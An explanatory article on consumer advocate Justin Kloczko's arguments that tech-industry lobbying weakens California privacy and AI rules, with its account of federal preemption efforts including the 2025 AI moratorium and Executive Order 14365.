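# Justin Kloczko on AI industry lobbying and federal preemption of state AI laws

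## Who is Justin Kloczko, and how did he come to oppose federal preemption?

Justin Kloczko writes and speaks about technology and privacy for Consumer Watchdog, a consumer group in Los Angeles. He argues that technology companies weaken California's AI rules and then press Congress for laws that would stop states from making their own. Federal law can displace state law in this way, which lawyers call preemption, because the Constitution makes valid federal law prevail. Kloczko first objected to preemption over privacy law, about three years before Congress considered overriding state AI laws.

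Kloczko was a newspaper reporter before he became an advocate. According to his Consumer Watchdog biography page, *Justin Kloczko*, he covered local government, schools and criminal justice for three Connecticut papers, then civil litigation for the Los Angeles Daily Journal. His stories there on corruption at the city attorney's office and the Department of Water and Power won Los Angeles Press Club awards and, according to the page, led to the prosecution of several officials. At Consumer Watchdog he also covers energy and insurance. He still looks at who endorsed a bill and who used to work for whom, even when the subject is a state agency he otherwise defends. In July 2023, according to Consumer Watchdog's index of his posts, he pointed out that California's new head of privacy enforcement had recently been a top lawyer for Amazon.

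Consumer Watchdog is a nonprofit that challenges insurance rate increases under Proposition 103, a 1988 California ballot measure that its founder wrote. It also sues, lobbies and publishes reports on health care, oil and technology. In a sworn filing with the state's insurance department, Consumer Watchdog (2024) reported that 42% of its funding for the two years to May 2024 came from legal fees and payments for taking part in rate cases, 35% from grants, 20% from individual contributions and 3% from investment income. It reported no corporate or government grants.

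### Floors and ceilings

How much a state's residents lose through preemption depends on how Congress writes it. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling forbids them to go further. In *How Consumers Lose If California's Landmark Privacy Law is Preempted*, for example, Consumer Watchdog's executive director, Carmen Balber, compared the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) with a 2022 federal bill. The CCPA lets people delete everything a company has collected about them since California enacted the law in 2018, whereas the federal bill reached back only two years.

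Suppose a retailer has kept a Californian's data since 2019, and in 2024 she asks it to delete the data. If the federal right to delete the last two years of data is a floor, she keeps her state right and the retailer must erase all five years. People in states without a privacy law gain the two-year right, and no one loses a right. If the federal right is a ceiling, the retailer must erase only what it has collected since 2022, and the California legislature can't require it to erase the rest. The two versions of the federal law differ only in their clause on state law.

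Congress has set minimum standards that states can exceed before. Balber cited the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, on financial privacy, and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, on medical records. Gramm-Leach-Bliley let California add its own protections, for example for what a bank learns about someone who is only considering opening an account.

### The first fight, 2022 and 2023

The federal bill in Balber's comparison was the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA). In 2022 Consumer Watchdog, Consumer Action, the Children's Advocacy Institute, the Consumer Protection Policy Center and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse wrote to Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, asking her to protect California's privacy law from the bill. Consumer Watchdog's announcement of the letter, *Privacy Groups Urge Pelosi to Halt Preemption of California Privacy Law*, carries Kloczko's byline,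 but the arguments in it are the coalition's.

The signatories called preemption "a false choice" because strong federal privacy laws already existed alongside stronger state ones. Their most concrete complaint was that the ADPPA, unlike California's law, would have exempted companies that supply data to government agencies. The coalition feared that police in states that had banned abortion could then buy location data instead of getting a warrant. The groups also objected that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally, would need years to write its rules, and that Californians would lose working protections in the meantime.

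Pelosi came out against the bill and it stalled, but the letter probably contributed little. She had raised doubts about preemption before the groups wrote, and the governor, the attorney general and the state's privacy regulator had also objected. Fortune (2024) reported that Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, blocked it in the Senate, and the local site Seattle24x7 attributes her objection to the bill's enforcement provisions.

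Kloczko returned to the subject in March 2023 with Consumer Watchdog's *Federal Data Privacy Preemption is Not Dead*. A House committee had just discussed the ADPPA again without voting on it. He reported that some members thought preemption essential to a uniform law, while others worried about the twenty-odd states that were considering their own bills. He argued that the bill "weakens, not strengthens" privacy in California, and that industry lobbyists could later weaken a federal law. California voters had guarded against that in their own state by passing a 2020 measure that lets the legislature amend the CCPA only in ways that benefit privacy, unless voters agree otherwise. A federal ceiling on state privacy laws would have moved the subject to Congress, which is under no such restriction.

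### The American Privacy Rights Act

In April 2024 Cantwell and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican from the same state, unveiled a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). It would have given Americans rights over how companies use, share and sell their data. According to Fortune, it would also have preempted all state privacy laws except those in a few areas such as civil rights, consumer protection and contracts.

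Kloczko wrote about APRA twice in a week. In the second post, Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Agency Talks Specter of Federal Preemption*, he reported from a meeting of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which writes and enforces rules under the state's privacy law. He wrote that APRA would "virtually defang" the agency by handing its work to the FTC, which would have two years to draft regulations. The agency's chair, Jennifer Urban, asked Congress to set a minimum standard, as California's voters had done. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had helped lead the 2020 ballot measure, called the bill "a wolf in sheep's clothing".

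On May 22, 2024, Consumer Watchdog made the same case in a letter to the House. The hearing record lists the letter among the documents that the Democratic minority submitted (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024). "APRA would put a lid on California's progress," Kloczko said in the group's press release. There, Consumer Watchdog also objected that the bill's definition of sensitive data left out sexual orientation, union membership and immigration status, and that the FTC would take over from the state agency with no additional money.

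Fortune's account supports Kloczko's description of the preemption as broad. But in the first of the two posts, he wrote that only voters, not legislators, can change the CCPA, which contradicts his more careful statement from 2023. He also criticized APRA for requiring people to sue in federal court, which he considers less friendly to plaintiffs, but he left out that the bill would have let people sue on many more grounds than the California law it would have replaced. That law lets individuals sue over data breaches and little else, while business groups counted more than ten new private causes of action in APRA.

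### Microsoft and Senator Cantwell

Consumer Watchdog's May 8 post, *Federal Privacy Law, Sponsored By Microsoft*, opens with an endorsement of APRA, then reveals that it came from Microsoft. Kloczko had done something similar in an earlier headline about a financial privacy bill backed by Wall Street. This time he also wrote that Microsoft had been Cantwell's "number one contributor" over her career in Congress, "donating over half a million dollars to her campaigns". He added that she had hired Microsoft employees for her office and had helped the company in the 1990s, when software makers wanted looser export controls.

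Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee publicized Microsoft's endorsement of the bill in *What Others Are Saying*, a page of tributes that quotes the company's chief privacy officer, Julie Brill.

Microsoft cannot legally have donated the money itself, because the Federal Election Commission (FEC) bars corporations from giving to federal candidates. A company may, however, set up a political action committee (PAC) that collects voluntary contributions and passes them on. When OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, credits a sum to a company, that sum combines gifts from the company's PAC, the PAC's members and the company's employees, according to Reuters' *Microsoft quietly prepares to avoid spotlight under Biden*.

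Microsoft's PAC appears to have supplied a small share of Cantwell's funding. It gave $5,000 to her joint fundraising committee in the second half of 2018, according to Microsoft's *MSPAC Non-Candidate Committee Contributions*, and another $5,000 to the successor committee in December 2019, according to ProPublica's *PAC Contributions to Cantwell Victory 2024 in the 2020 cycle*. By July 2020, the Public Affairs Council's *Candidates Not Accepting Corporate PAC Contributions* (2020) listed her among the members who refused such money. Legilist's *Campaign Finance*, which draws on federal records, shows that her 2024 campaign received $11.1 million, including $10.1 million from individuals and $76,800 from PACs and other committees. Microsoft's PAC is not among the largest of those committee donors.

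These figures don't settle whether the career total Kloczko gives is right, but they change what it would mean. A PAC may give a candidate no more than $5,000 per election, so a sum above half a million dollars would have to be mostly personal gifts from people who work at Microsoft, one of the biggest employers in Cantwell's state. Such gifts are evidence that Cantwell has support among her constituents, but much weaker evidence that the company bought a bill, and the word "donating" obscures that difference.

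Cantwell's privacy record also fits poorly with the portrayal of her as a Microsoft ally. She had stopped the 2022 bill, which would also have preempted state laws. In an April 2024 report in The Spokesman-Review, more than a dozen current and former congressional aides and others close to her committee named her as a primary reason for the long impasse on privacy legislation.

Businesses were divided over APRA. Kloczko listed several trade associations in favor, among them NetChoice, whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon. But on the same day that Consumer Watchdog wrote to the House, a group of business associations sent the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Final APRA Coalition Letter* (2024), which opposed the bill and predicted "devastating consequences for the American economy". They objected to the new rights to sue. The title "Sponsored By Microsoft" reflects Microsoft's support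 for the bill but omits that much of organized business thought it far too strict.

### The supporters' answer, and the end of the bill

Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee summarized her September 2024 speech in *Cantwell Lays Out Reasons Why Urgency for US National Privacy Standard*. She argued that businesses need a single national privacy law, that the public overwhelmingly wants Congress to act, and that AI will make privacy harms worse. A single law appeals to companies because it offers predictability, which Fortune compared to the benefit Europe's data protection law had brought firms there.

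Kloczko's own numbers support a better argument for the bill. He counted 18 states with consumer privacy laws. People in the other 32 had no such law to lose, and APRA would have given them enforceable rights for the first time. Balber's reply, made about the earlier bill, was that a federal floor would do the same for them without weakening Californians' protections. A bill could be drafted that way, but it is unclear whether it could pass, given how many members of Congress regarded preemption as the point of having a federal law.

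Privacy advocates disagreed about how weak these bills were. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has since told Congress that the negotiators of the earlier bipartisan bills set out to write something "stronger than the strongest state law". In June 2024, the digital rights group EFF (2024) published a coalition letter attacking APRA's preemption clause, but many of the signatories took no position on the bill as a whole. Kloczko was one of the harsher critics, judging the bill worse than nothing for Californians and not very good for anyone else.

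The sponsors kept redrafting APRA. They formally introduced it as H.R. 8818 on June 25, 2024, according to the law firm Hunton, two days before the House Energy and Commerce Committee was due to debate and amend it. On June 27, as members and observers were filing in, a staffer announced that the session was canceled. Axios (2024) blamed attacks from House leadership and industry and called the bill "all but dead". The Record's *As backlash mounts, data privacy bill markup is canceled* reported that civil rights and privacy groups had also been attacking the bill that week. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) welcomed the cancellation as a chance to rework the language on preemption and private lawsuits, and named Texas and Virginia as the models to follow. APRA never reached a vote in the full House.

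The dispute continued in June 2026, when the CPPA, now called CalPrivacy, joined attorneys general and other state agencies in opposing a new federal bill, the SECURE Data Act. The agency warned in *The California Privacy Protection Agency Opposes Federal Legislation* (2026) that the act would largely replace California's privacy laws with weaker protections. EPIC regards this bill as a ceiling set below even the weakest state law, which is much closer to what Kloczko had said of the earlier bills.

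### From privacy to AI

The argument involved AI from the start. The 2022 coalition wanted to save, among other rights, the right to opt out of automated decision-making, in which software makes or strongly shapes decisions such as who gets a loan or a job. Kloczko moved further into the subject in early 2024, with a January report on Wall Street's use of AI and a March opinion piece for the news site CalMatters. That May, he complained that APRA would hamper the rules on automated decision-making that the CPPA was then drafting.

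Kloczko's later case against the AI companies has three steps: Congress stalls, states act, and the companies then ask Washington for a weaker rule that binds the states. He set out the first two on April 26, 2024, in Consumer Watchdog's *As Washington Stalls, CA Legislature Advances A Number of Tech and Privacy Bills*. He wrote that the public was turning to the states because Congress was passing so few laws, and he used a week's worth of California bills to show it. One would let people refuse the sale of their data with a single browser setting. Another would make companies assess their automated decision systems for discrimination. He added the third step twelve days later, in the post on Microsoft. That step had the least support in 2024, when industry was lobbying for conflicting things, but it matters most for judging what he said about the moratorium, the 2025 proposal in Congress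 to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years.

The April post also contains an early mention of SB 1047, the California bill to require safety testing of the largest AI models. Kloczko joked that the bill's full name sounded as if an AI had written it. He described its safeguards and penalties in a paragraph but did not yet argue for it.

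## What does he say AI companies' lobbying does in Sacramento?

Kloczko argues that technology companies get what they want from California's government by persuading the governor to veto bills and persuading lawmakers and regulators to weaken much of the rest. He made the claim about vetoes in Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It* on September 30, 2024, the day after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Newsom had just publicized 17 AI bills he had signed, including one that makes developers disclose the data they use to train their systems. In response, Kloczko pointed to five bills Newsom had vetoed that month. He wrote that the governor had "listened to the Metas, Googles, and OpenAIs of the world".

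### Five vetoes

SB 1047 would have required developers of advanced AI models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to shut their models down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Kloczko defended the bill that summer in Consumer Watchdog's *Key AI and Data Privacy Bills Move Through CA Legislature*. He wrote that it was "calling their bluff" because companies had already voluntarily promised to do most of what it required, and he pointed out that it would cover only models costing at least $100 million to train.

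In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected to the bill's scope. He wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for not taking into account whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He thought California acting alone "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

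A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the most advanced and costly systems, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2025 Legislative Bill Summary* (2025). A narrow scope alone was therefore not enough to make him veto a bill. The two bills differed more in the burden they placed on companies. According to CalMatters (2025), the first would have mandated safeguards and exposed developers to liability, while SB 53 has them publish their safety frameworks and creates a way to report incidents. That difference fits Kloczko's suspicion, but the governor may simply have thought the first bill required too much.

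Kloczko listed Google, Meta, OpenAI, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and Anthropic as opponents who had lobbied Newsom's office to kill SB 1047. He was wrong about Anthropic, or at least out of date. In July 2024 the company asked for amendments before it would support the bill. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, made many of them, and on August 21 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Kloczko noted that Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, backed the bill outright. Pelosi opposed it.

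Two of the other bills would have amended the state's privacy law. AB 3048, which the CPPA co-sponsored, would have required web browsers and phone operating systems to offer a single setting that tells businesses not to sell or share a person's data. A dozen business groups asked for a veto in the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 3048 (Lowenthal) California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024), arguing, among other things, that companies offer phone software worldwide and can't easily alter it for Californians alone. One signatory was TechNet, a trade association whose members include Meta, Apple, Google and Amazon.

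In his *AB 3048 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote that he was concerned about placing a mandate on operating systems, since no major phone system had an opt-out setting. He added that most browsers either had the setting or could get it through a plug-in. Kloczko challenged the point about browsers in Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom's Veto of Bill Allowing Consumers to Globally Opt Out*, saying that Chrome, Safari and Edge had nearly 90% of the market and none of them offered the setting. He was troubled by how much power "companies such as Google appear to have" over the governor's office. His answer on browsers was good, but he didn't address operating systems, Newsom's main concern. In 2025 Newsom signed AB 566, which, according to EPIC, requires browsers to support the setting from January 2027, so his concern about operating systems was evidently sincere.

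California already required businesses to get consent before selling or sharing the data of anyone under 16. AB 1949 would have raised the age to 18 and required consent for collecting and using the data too. Newsom wrote in his *AB 1949 Veto Message* (2024) that businesses would have to separate adults from minors whenever they collected data, "with unclear effects on children's privacy". Three weeks earlier, eight trade groups had told him in a letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1949 (Wicks) California Consumer Privacy Act of 2020* (2024), that the bill would force companies to check everyone's age and so to gather more data. The arguments are similar enough to suggest that Newsom found the letter persuasive, though he could have reached the same view without it.

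The last two bills concerned self-driving vehicles:

- AB 2286, which unions backed, would have required a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles weighing 10,000 pounds or more. Newsom replied in his *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024) that 35 jurisdictions had authorized testing of such vehicles, that California was the only state actively prohibiting them, and that state regulators had just drafted detailed rules. Kloczko called the draft rules weaker than the bill. He left out that the trucks weren't yet legal in California.
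- AB 3061 would have made manufacturers report collisions and "disengagements", when a vehicle drops out of autonomous mode. According to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), Newsom supported the aim but wrote that the Department of Motor Vehicles could not meet the bill's deadlines.

Kloczko's strongest evidence is that TechNet opposed all five bills and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed all but AB 3061. But he picked these bills because Newsom had vetoed them, and he doesn't say how many of the 17 signed bills TechNet had opposed. Without that number, we can't tell whether its opposition makes a veto more likely. Kloczko also objected that Newsom's new group of AI advisers included a professor who had opposed SB 1047 and founded an AI start-up. That is fair to disclose, but it does little to explain why Newsom vetoed a bill on truck drivers.

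### Changing a bill before the vote

Amendments are better evidence of influence than vetoes because anyone can compare versions of a bill. AB 1949, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, is a good example. Existing law requires a business to get consent only if it has "actual knowledge" of a minor's age, though willfully disregarding age counts as knowledge. The bill's first version dropped that condition. Kloczko thought this would matter most for companies like Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition and can avoid the consent rule by not claiming to know the ages of people in its database.

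The California Chamber of Commerce asked for the condition to be restored, and Wicks agreed to do so in the Senate Judiciary Committee. (Kloczko first reported, wrongly, that she had agreed to "remove" it, but he described the change correctly by September.) His later description of the bill as "gutted" goes too far, because a late amendment required businesses to treat anyone who sends a signal that they are under 18 as a minor. The Chamber complained that this left the knowledge standard "nearly meaningless". It still wanted the bill vetoed, having offered to drop its opposition only if Wicks limited the bill to the sale and sharing of 16- and 17-year-olds' data.

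Kloczko wrote that Workday, which sells software for managing staff, helped write AB 2930. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wanted the bill to make companies show that their automated decision systems don't discriminate. According to Kloczko, Workday had circulated a confidential model bill among state lawmakers, and similar wording appeared in bills in California and five other states. One clause covered only tools that a company had "specifically developed and marketed" or modified to be the controlling factor in a decision. Under that clause, a lender could have argued that its software was never specifically meant to decide who gets a loan.

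Workday was open about its involvement in California. Bauer-Kahan's press release quoted a company lobbyist who was "pleased to have contributed to its development". But as Kloczko's post acknowledged, the clause he thought most useful to Workday had already come out of the bill by the summer of 2024. AB 2930 never became law, and Bauer-Kahan's next attempt, AB 1018, stalled on the Senate floor in 2025.

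### The privacy agency's rules

The CPPA's rules on automated decision systems are the best-documented case of weakening Kloczko has written about. Proposition 24, the 2020 ballot measure, required the agency to write rules on people's rights to learn about such systems and opt out of them. In April 2025 the agency's board proposed much narrower rules than its first drafts. Kloczko objected in *California's battle over data privacy and algorithm protections reaches a crossroads*, a commentary for CalMatters. He described a restaurant worker whose tips depend on scheduling software, which might penalize her for her breaks or her home address without her knowledge. He thought she should have a right to know how the software decides and to refuse its decision.

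The board voted unanimously for the narrower draft on May 1, and Kloczko called the rules "gutted" in Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms*. The cuts included:

- insurance, criminal justice and essential goods, which the board struck from the "significant decisions" that give people rights, leaving lending, employment, housing, education and health care
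- the right of workers to opt out when AI profiles them
- the duty to assess risks before using behavioral advertising, which targets people according to their online activity
- every use of the phrase "artificial intelligence"

Kloczko gave the example of a grocery service that uses customers' income and location to decide who gets the fastest delivery, perhaps during a natural disaster. After the cuts, the rules would not prevent this.

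The board also changed what counts as an automated decision. Kloczko reported in Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*, on the final vote of July 24, that the definition now seemed to cover only systems that replace human judgment, whereas the May draft had included systems that substantially facilitate a decision. He feared that companies would escape the rules by having an employee approve whatever the software produced. The nonprofit TechEquity cited a news report that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. The adopted text partly addresses this concern by counting a person as involved only if they understand the system's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who spends a second on each case should fail that test if the agency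 enforces it.

Kloczko said the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the governor, some legislators and Mactaggart asked for the cuts. LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules* likewise reported pressure from business groups, lawmakers and Newsom, and said that businesses and their representatives had submitted 90% of the early comments on the drafts. Nearly 30 unions and privacy and digital rights groups wrote against the cuts in April. About a week later, Newsom told the agency that it could do its job "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". Agency staff estimated that the changes would reduce businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million and exempt 90% of the companies originally covered.

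The agency said it made the cuts to simplify the rules and reduce costs to businesses, which is what businesses had asked for. The rules probably wouldn't have shrunk this much without the lobbying. But Mactaggart was a leader of the Proposition 24 campaign, so he seems unlikely to have simply given in to industry. He objected partly because he thought the drafts went further than the statute allowed. Kloczko replied that the measure's wording gave the agency broad authority. He also pointed to the departure of the agency's first director and the removal of Vinhcent Le, its most privacy-minded board member.

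Kloczko conceded in these posts that Californians would have more protection than people in most states. The agency's chair, Urban, called the final rules "strong" and "reasonable". Kloczko reported that many industry groups now supported them, but Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Adopts Automated Tech, Cyber Rules* (2025) described a backlash that included industry groups.

### Prices set from personal data

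Kloczko both campaigned for and commented on AB 446, a bill by Assemblymember Chris Ward that Consumer Watchdog co-sponsored. The bill was aimed at surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to charge people different prices for the same thing. In one of Consumer Watchdog's tests, two people requested identical Lyft rides and one paid $5 more. The group admitted that it didn't know why, so the test doesn't show that personal data caused the difference.

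AB 446 originally applied to all businesses, and Ward added exceptions for loyalty programs and for discounts to groups such as students and veterans. The Assembly passed it 47 to 20 in May 2025. On August 29 the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to grocery stores. Ward shelved the bill the following week, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Surveillance Pricing Measure Held Back by Sponsor* (2025), and said Californians deserved better than "watered-down half measures".

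In Consumer Watchdog's *Industry Disinformation Kills Surveillance Pricing Bill*, Kloczko blamed the bill's failure on "a lot of misunderstanding" that had apparently misled Senate leaders. The group accused opponents of running ads claiming the bill would end discounts it expressly allowed. The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 446* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, confirms that it contained exceptions for discounts. The analysis also records a more technical objection from advertisers and other industry groups, who said the bill treated aggregated data as personal.

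The same analysis lists 50 opponents and 31 supporters. TechNet is among the opponents, but most are retailers, hotels, insurers, property owners and local chambers of commerce, and no AI developer appears by name. California business in general defeated the bill, and technology companies were one part of that opposition. The Appropriations Committee decides largely out of public view, as Consumer Watchdog complained, so outsiders can't tell whether it acted on the advertisements, the lobbying or its members' own doubts.

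Ward tried again in 2026 with AB 2564. The Senate passed it 22 to 14, but the Assembly never held the required final vote before the session ended at midnight. In Consumer Watchdog's *Surveillance Pricing Bill Dies*, Kloczko listed the discounts the bill would still have allowed, including those for first-time visitors and for customers trying to cancel a membership. He argued that small shops rarely have the data or software for surveillance pricing. In Gizmodo's *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline*, the California Retailers Association called the bill "overly broad" and said it would put individualized discounts at risk. The association also said it would accept a law against using personal information to raise prices unfairly.

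### Money and results

In 2025 Google spent more than $3 million on lobbying in Sacramento and Meta nearly $5 million, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026). Both spent much more in the second half of the year, and both listed AB 1064, a bill on children's use of chatbots, among the bills they lobbied on. These totals cover all of the companies' lobbying, so they don't show what either spent on any one bill. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, said social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session, a figure the newspaper found hard to verify. She also said the bill had not reached the governor's desk as a result, but it did reach him and he vetoed it.

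AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexual exchanges with them. A milder bill, SB 243, requires companies to tell users that a chatbot isn't a person when they might mistake it for one, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (2025), by Cristiano Lima-Strong, compares what groups active on both bills spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, whose funders include Google, Apple and Amazon, each spent nearly $200,000. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, spent about $94,000, and Tech Oversight California spent $1,500.

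SB 243 followed the course that Kloczko describes. Several industry groups opposed it until its author, Senator Steve Padilla, made concessions, then supported it as an alternative to AB 1064. The amendments removed outside audits and added exemptions for products such as video games. Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and California's pediatricians withdrew their support. But two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that the governor's office had also been consulted on recent amendments. Padilla defended the changes as necessary to get any protection signed, and Newsom signed the bill.

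It is less clear whether lobbying influenced Newsom's veto of AB 1064. He wrote that the bill's restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. The head of the Chamber of Progress had argued in a newspaper that the bill's definition would fit almost any AI tool. As with AB 1949, the governor's main argument was much like the companies', but nothing on record shows whether the lobbying changed his mind. A coalition led by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator asked him to veto both chatbot bills, but he vetoed only one.

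CalMatters found similarly mixed results across the 2025 session. Only one of six bills on algorithmic pricing became law, and proposals to make data centers disclose their water and power use failed. But privacy advocates won an outright victory with the new browser setting. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version the year before, after TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce asked him to.

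## What has Washington tried to do to state AI laws, and how has he responded?

Between May 2025 and December 2026, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their AI laws through a budget bill and then a defense bill, and President Trump tried to deter the states by executive order. Congress has not passed a law displacing state AI rules, though a bipartisan bill is pending. Kloczko appears to have said very little about this in public. His most relevant comment is one sentence in a July 2025 post about California's privacy agency.

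### The ten-year moratorium

The moratorium first appeared in May 2025, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's part of the budget bill that carried Trump's tax cuts. A budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, so the moratorium's supporters would not need Democratic votes. Under section 43201(c), states and localities could keep their AI laws and pass new ones, but for ten years they couldn't enforce any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

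The section exempted laws that mainly removed obstacles to AI, for example by speeding up permits. It also exempted general laws that placed the same requirement on AI as on other systems doing a comparable job. The version the House passed on May 22, by 215 votes to 214, also exempted laws that carry criminal penalties.

Supporters and opponents disagreed about how much state law those exceptions would preserve. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who helped draft the moratorium, said states could still enforce traditional consumer protection laws, according to Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025). A bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general had asked Congress to reject the moratorium the week before. A coalition of civil society groups called its scope "sweeping" in the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The advocacy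 group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) compared the moratorium's wording with a sample of state laws already in force and concluded that it could also cover laws on data privacy and social media algorithms.

### Two test cases from California

That spring, Kloczko was working on the surveillance pricing bill AB 446 and the CPPA's rules on automated decisions. Both show how the wording would have worked.

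The moratorium broadly defined an automated decision system as any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI whose output materially influences or replaces a human decision. That output could be as simple as a score or a recommendation.

The CPPA's rules would almost certainly have fallen under the moratorium. In his May 1 post for Consumer Watchdog, Kloczko imagined a school that uses an algorithm to award scholarships based on factors such as grades, financial need and zip code. He thought the school should tell applicants which factors count and let them ask for a human decision. An algorithm that ranks applicants influences who gets the money, so it meets the federal definition. The school's duties arise only because it uses an algorithm, so the exception for general laws would not have covered them, and California could not have enforced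 them until 2035.

The moratorium covered systems that influence a decision as well as those that replace one, so it would have made the narrower definition that Kloczko criticized in July almost irrelevant. The California Privacy Protection Agency opposed the provision in a May 12 letter to the committee's leaders, *Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

AB 446 is a harder case. If an app charges one customer $5 more because her purchase history suggests she will pay it, the software that sets the price is an automated decision system. But the bill prohibited using personal information to adjust a price, which on its face would also cover a clerk who looked up her history and raised the price by hand. California could therefore have argued that AB 446 was a general law and qualified for the exception.

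The company could have replied that the exception compared AI with other systems, not with clerks, and that the federal definition covered nearly all pricing software, leaving hardly anything to compare. Either side might have won, but until a court decided, any company that California accused of surveillance pricing would have had a plausible reason to resist, so Obernolte's assurance about consumer protection was weaker than it sounded.

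Kloczko doesn't seem to have made this connection in print. Consumer Watchdog's index of his posts (2025) lists pieces about AB 446 on May 6 and May 12 and an opinion piece on pricing in the San Francisco Standard later that month, but no post devoted to the moratorium. The headline of his May 1 post, in which the privacy agency "goes DOGE", refers to Trump's cost-cutting office, but the post was about Sacramento.

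### The Senate removes it

Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition on federal money. A version from Senator Ted Cruz of Texas would have required states to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive certain funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. The California Privacy Protection Agency objected in a June 23 letter, *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), which described the measure as a prohibition on all states, although a state could formally have kept its laws by giving up the money.

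At the end of June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a revised moratorium. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, supporters renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it from ten years to five and added exceptions, including one for generally applicable laws. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the provision from the bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

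The opposition was less unanimous than the vote suggests. Cruz voted for removal after the compromise collapsed, and other senators who had been willing to accept some version presumably did the same. Republicans were trying again within five months.

Kloczko commented once in this period, in a July 24 Consumer Watchdog post on the privacy agency's final vote. He wrote that the Trump administration had that week offered AI developers "a virtual free pass" and had justified it by the need to win a race for AI. The White House had published its AI Action Plan the day before. The plan included an instruction for federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, which revived part of the idea the Senate had just rejected. Kloczko mentioned neither that instruction nor the moratorium. He argued that California's agency was retreating at the same time as Washington.

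### The defense bill

In November 2025 Republican leaders looked for a way to put preemption into the defense bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and others were circulating the idea. The CPPA, by then using the name CalPrivacy, opposed it before they had published any text. Its executive director, Tom Kemp, said that this proposal and a draft executive order "would rob millions of Californians of rights they already enjoy" (CalPrivacy, 2025).

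The leaders left preemption out of the final defense bill. The Institute for Law & AI observed that more politicians had by then turned against the summer's moratorium approach, which would have nearly eliminated state regulation aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing". Kloczko describes companies asking Washington for a weak rule that binds the states. The moratorium went further, because it would have left companies with no federal rule to follow. He has made no known comment on the defense bill.

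### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so Trump directed federal agencies to sue states, withhold money from them and look for existing federal powers that might override their laws. Most of the agencies were slow. In June 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a generally pro-business group, found that Commerce and the FTC had missed their deadlines. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the situation in late November.

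| Who | What Trump told them to do | What they had done |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court | Sued over Colorado's AI Act; Colorado replaced the law before any ruling |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state AI laws and deny those states leftover BEAD money | Had published neither the list nor the funding notice by June 2026 |
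| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws | Was still waiting for Commerce's list in June 2026 |
| FTC | Explain when federal law against deception overrides state AI laws | Voted 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026, to seek comment on a draft |
| White House advisers | Recommend a law to Congress | Published a framework on March 20, 2026 |

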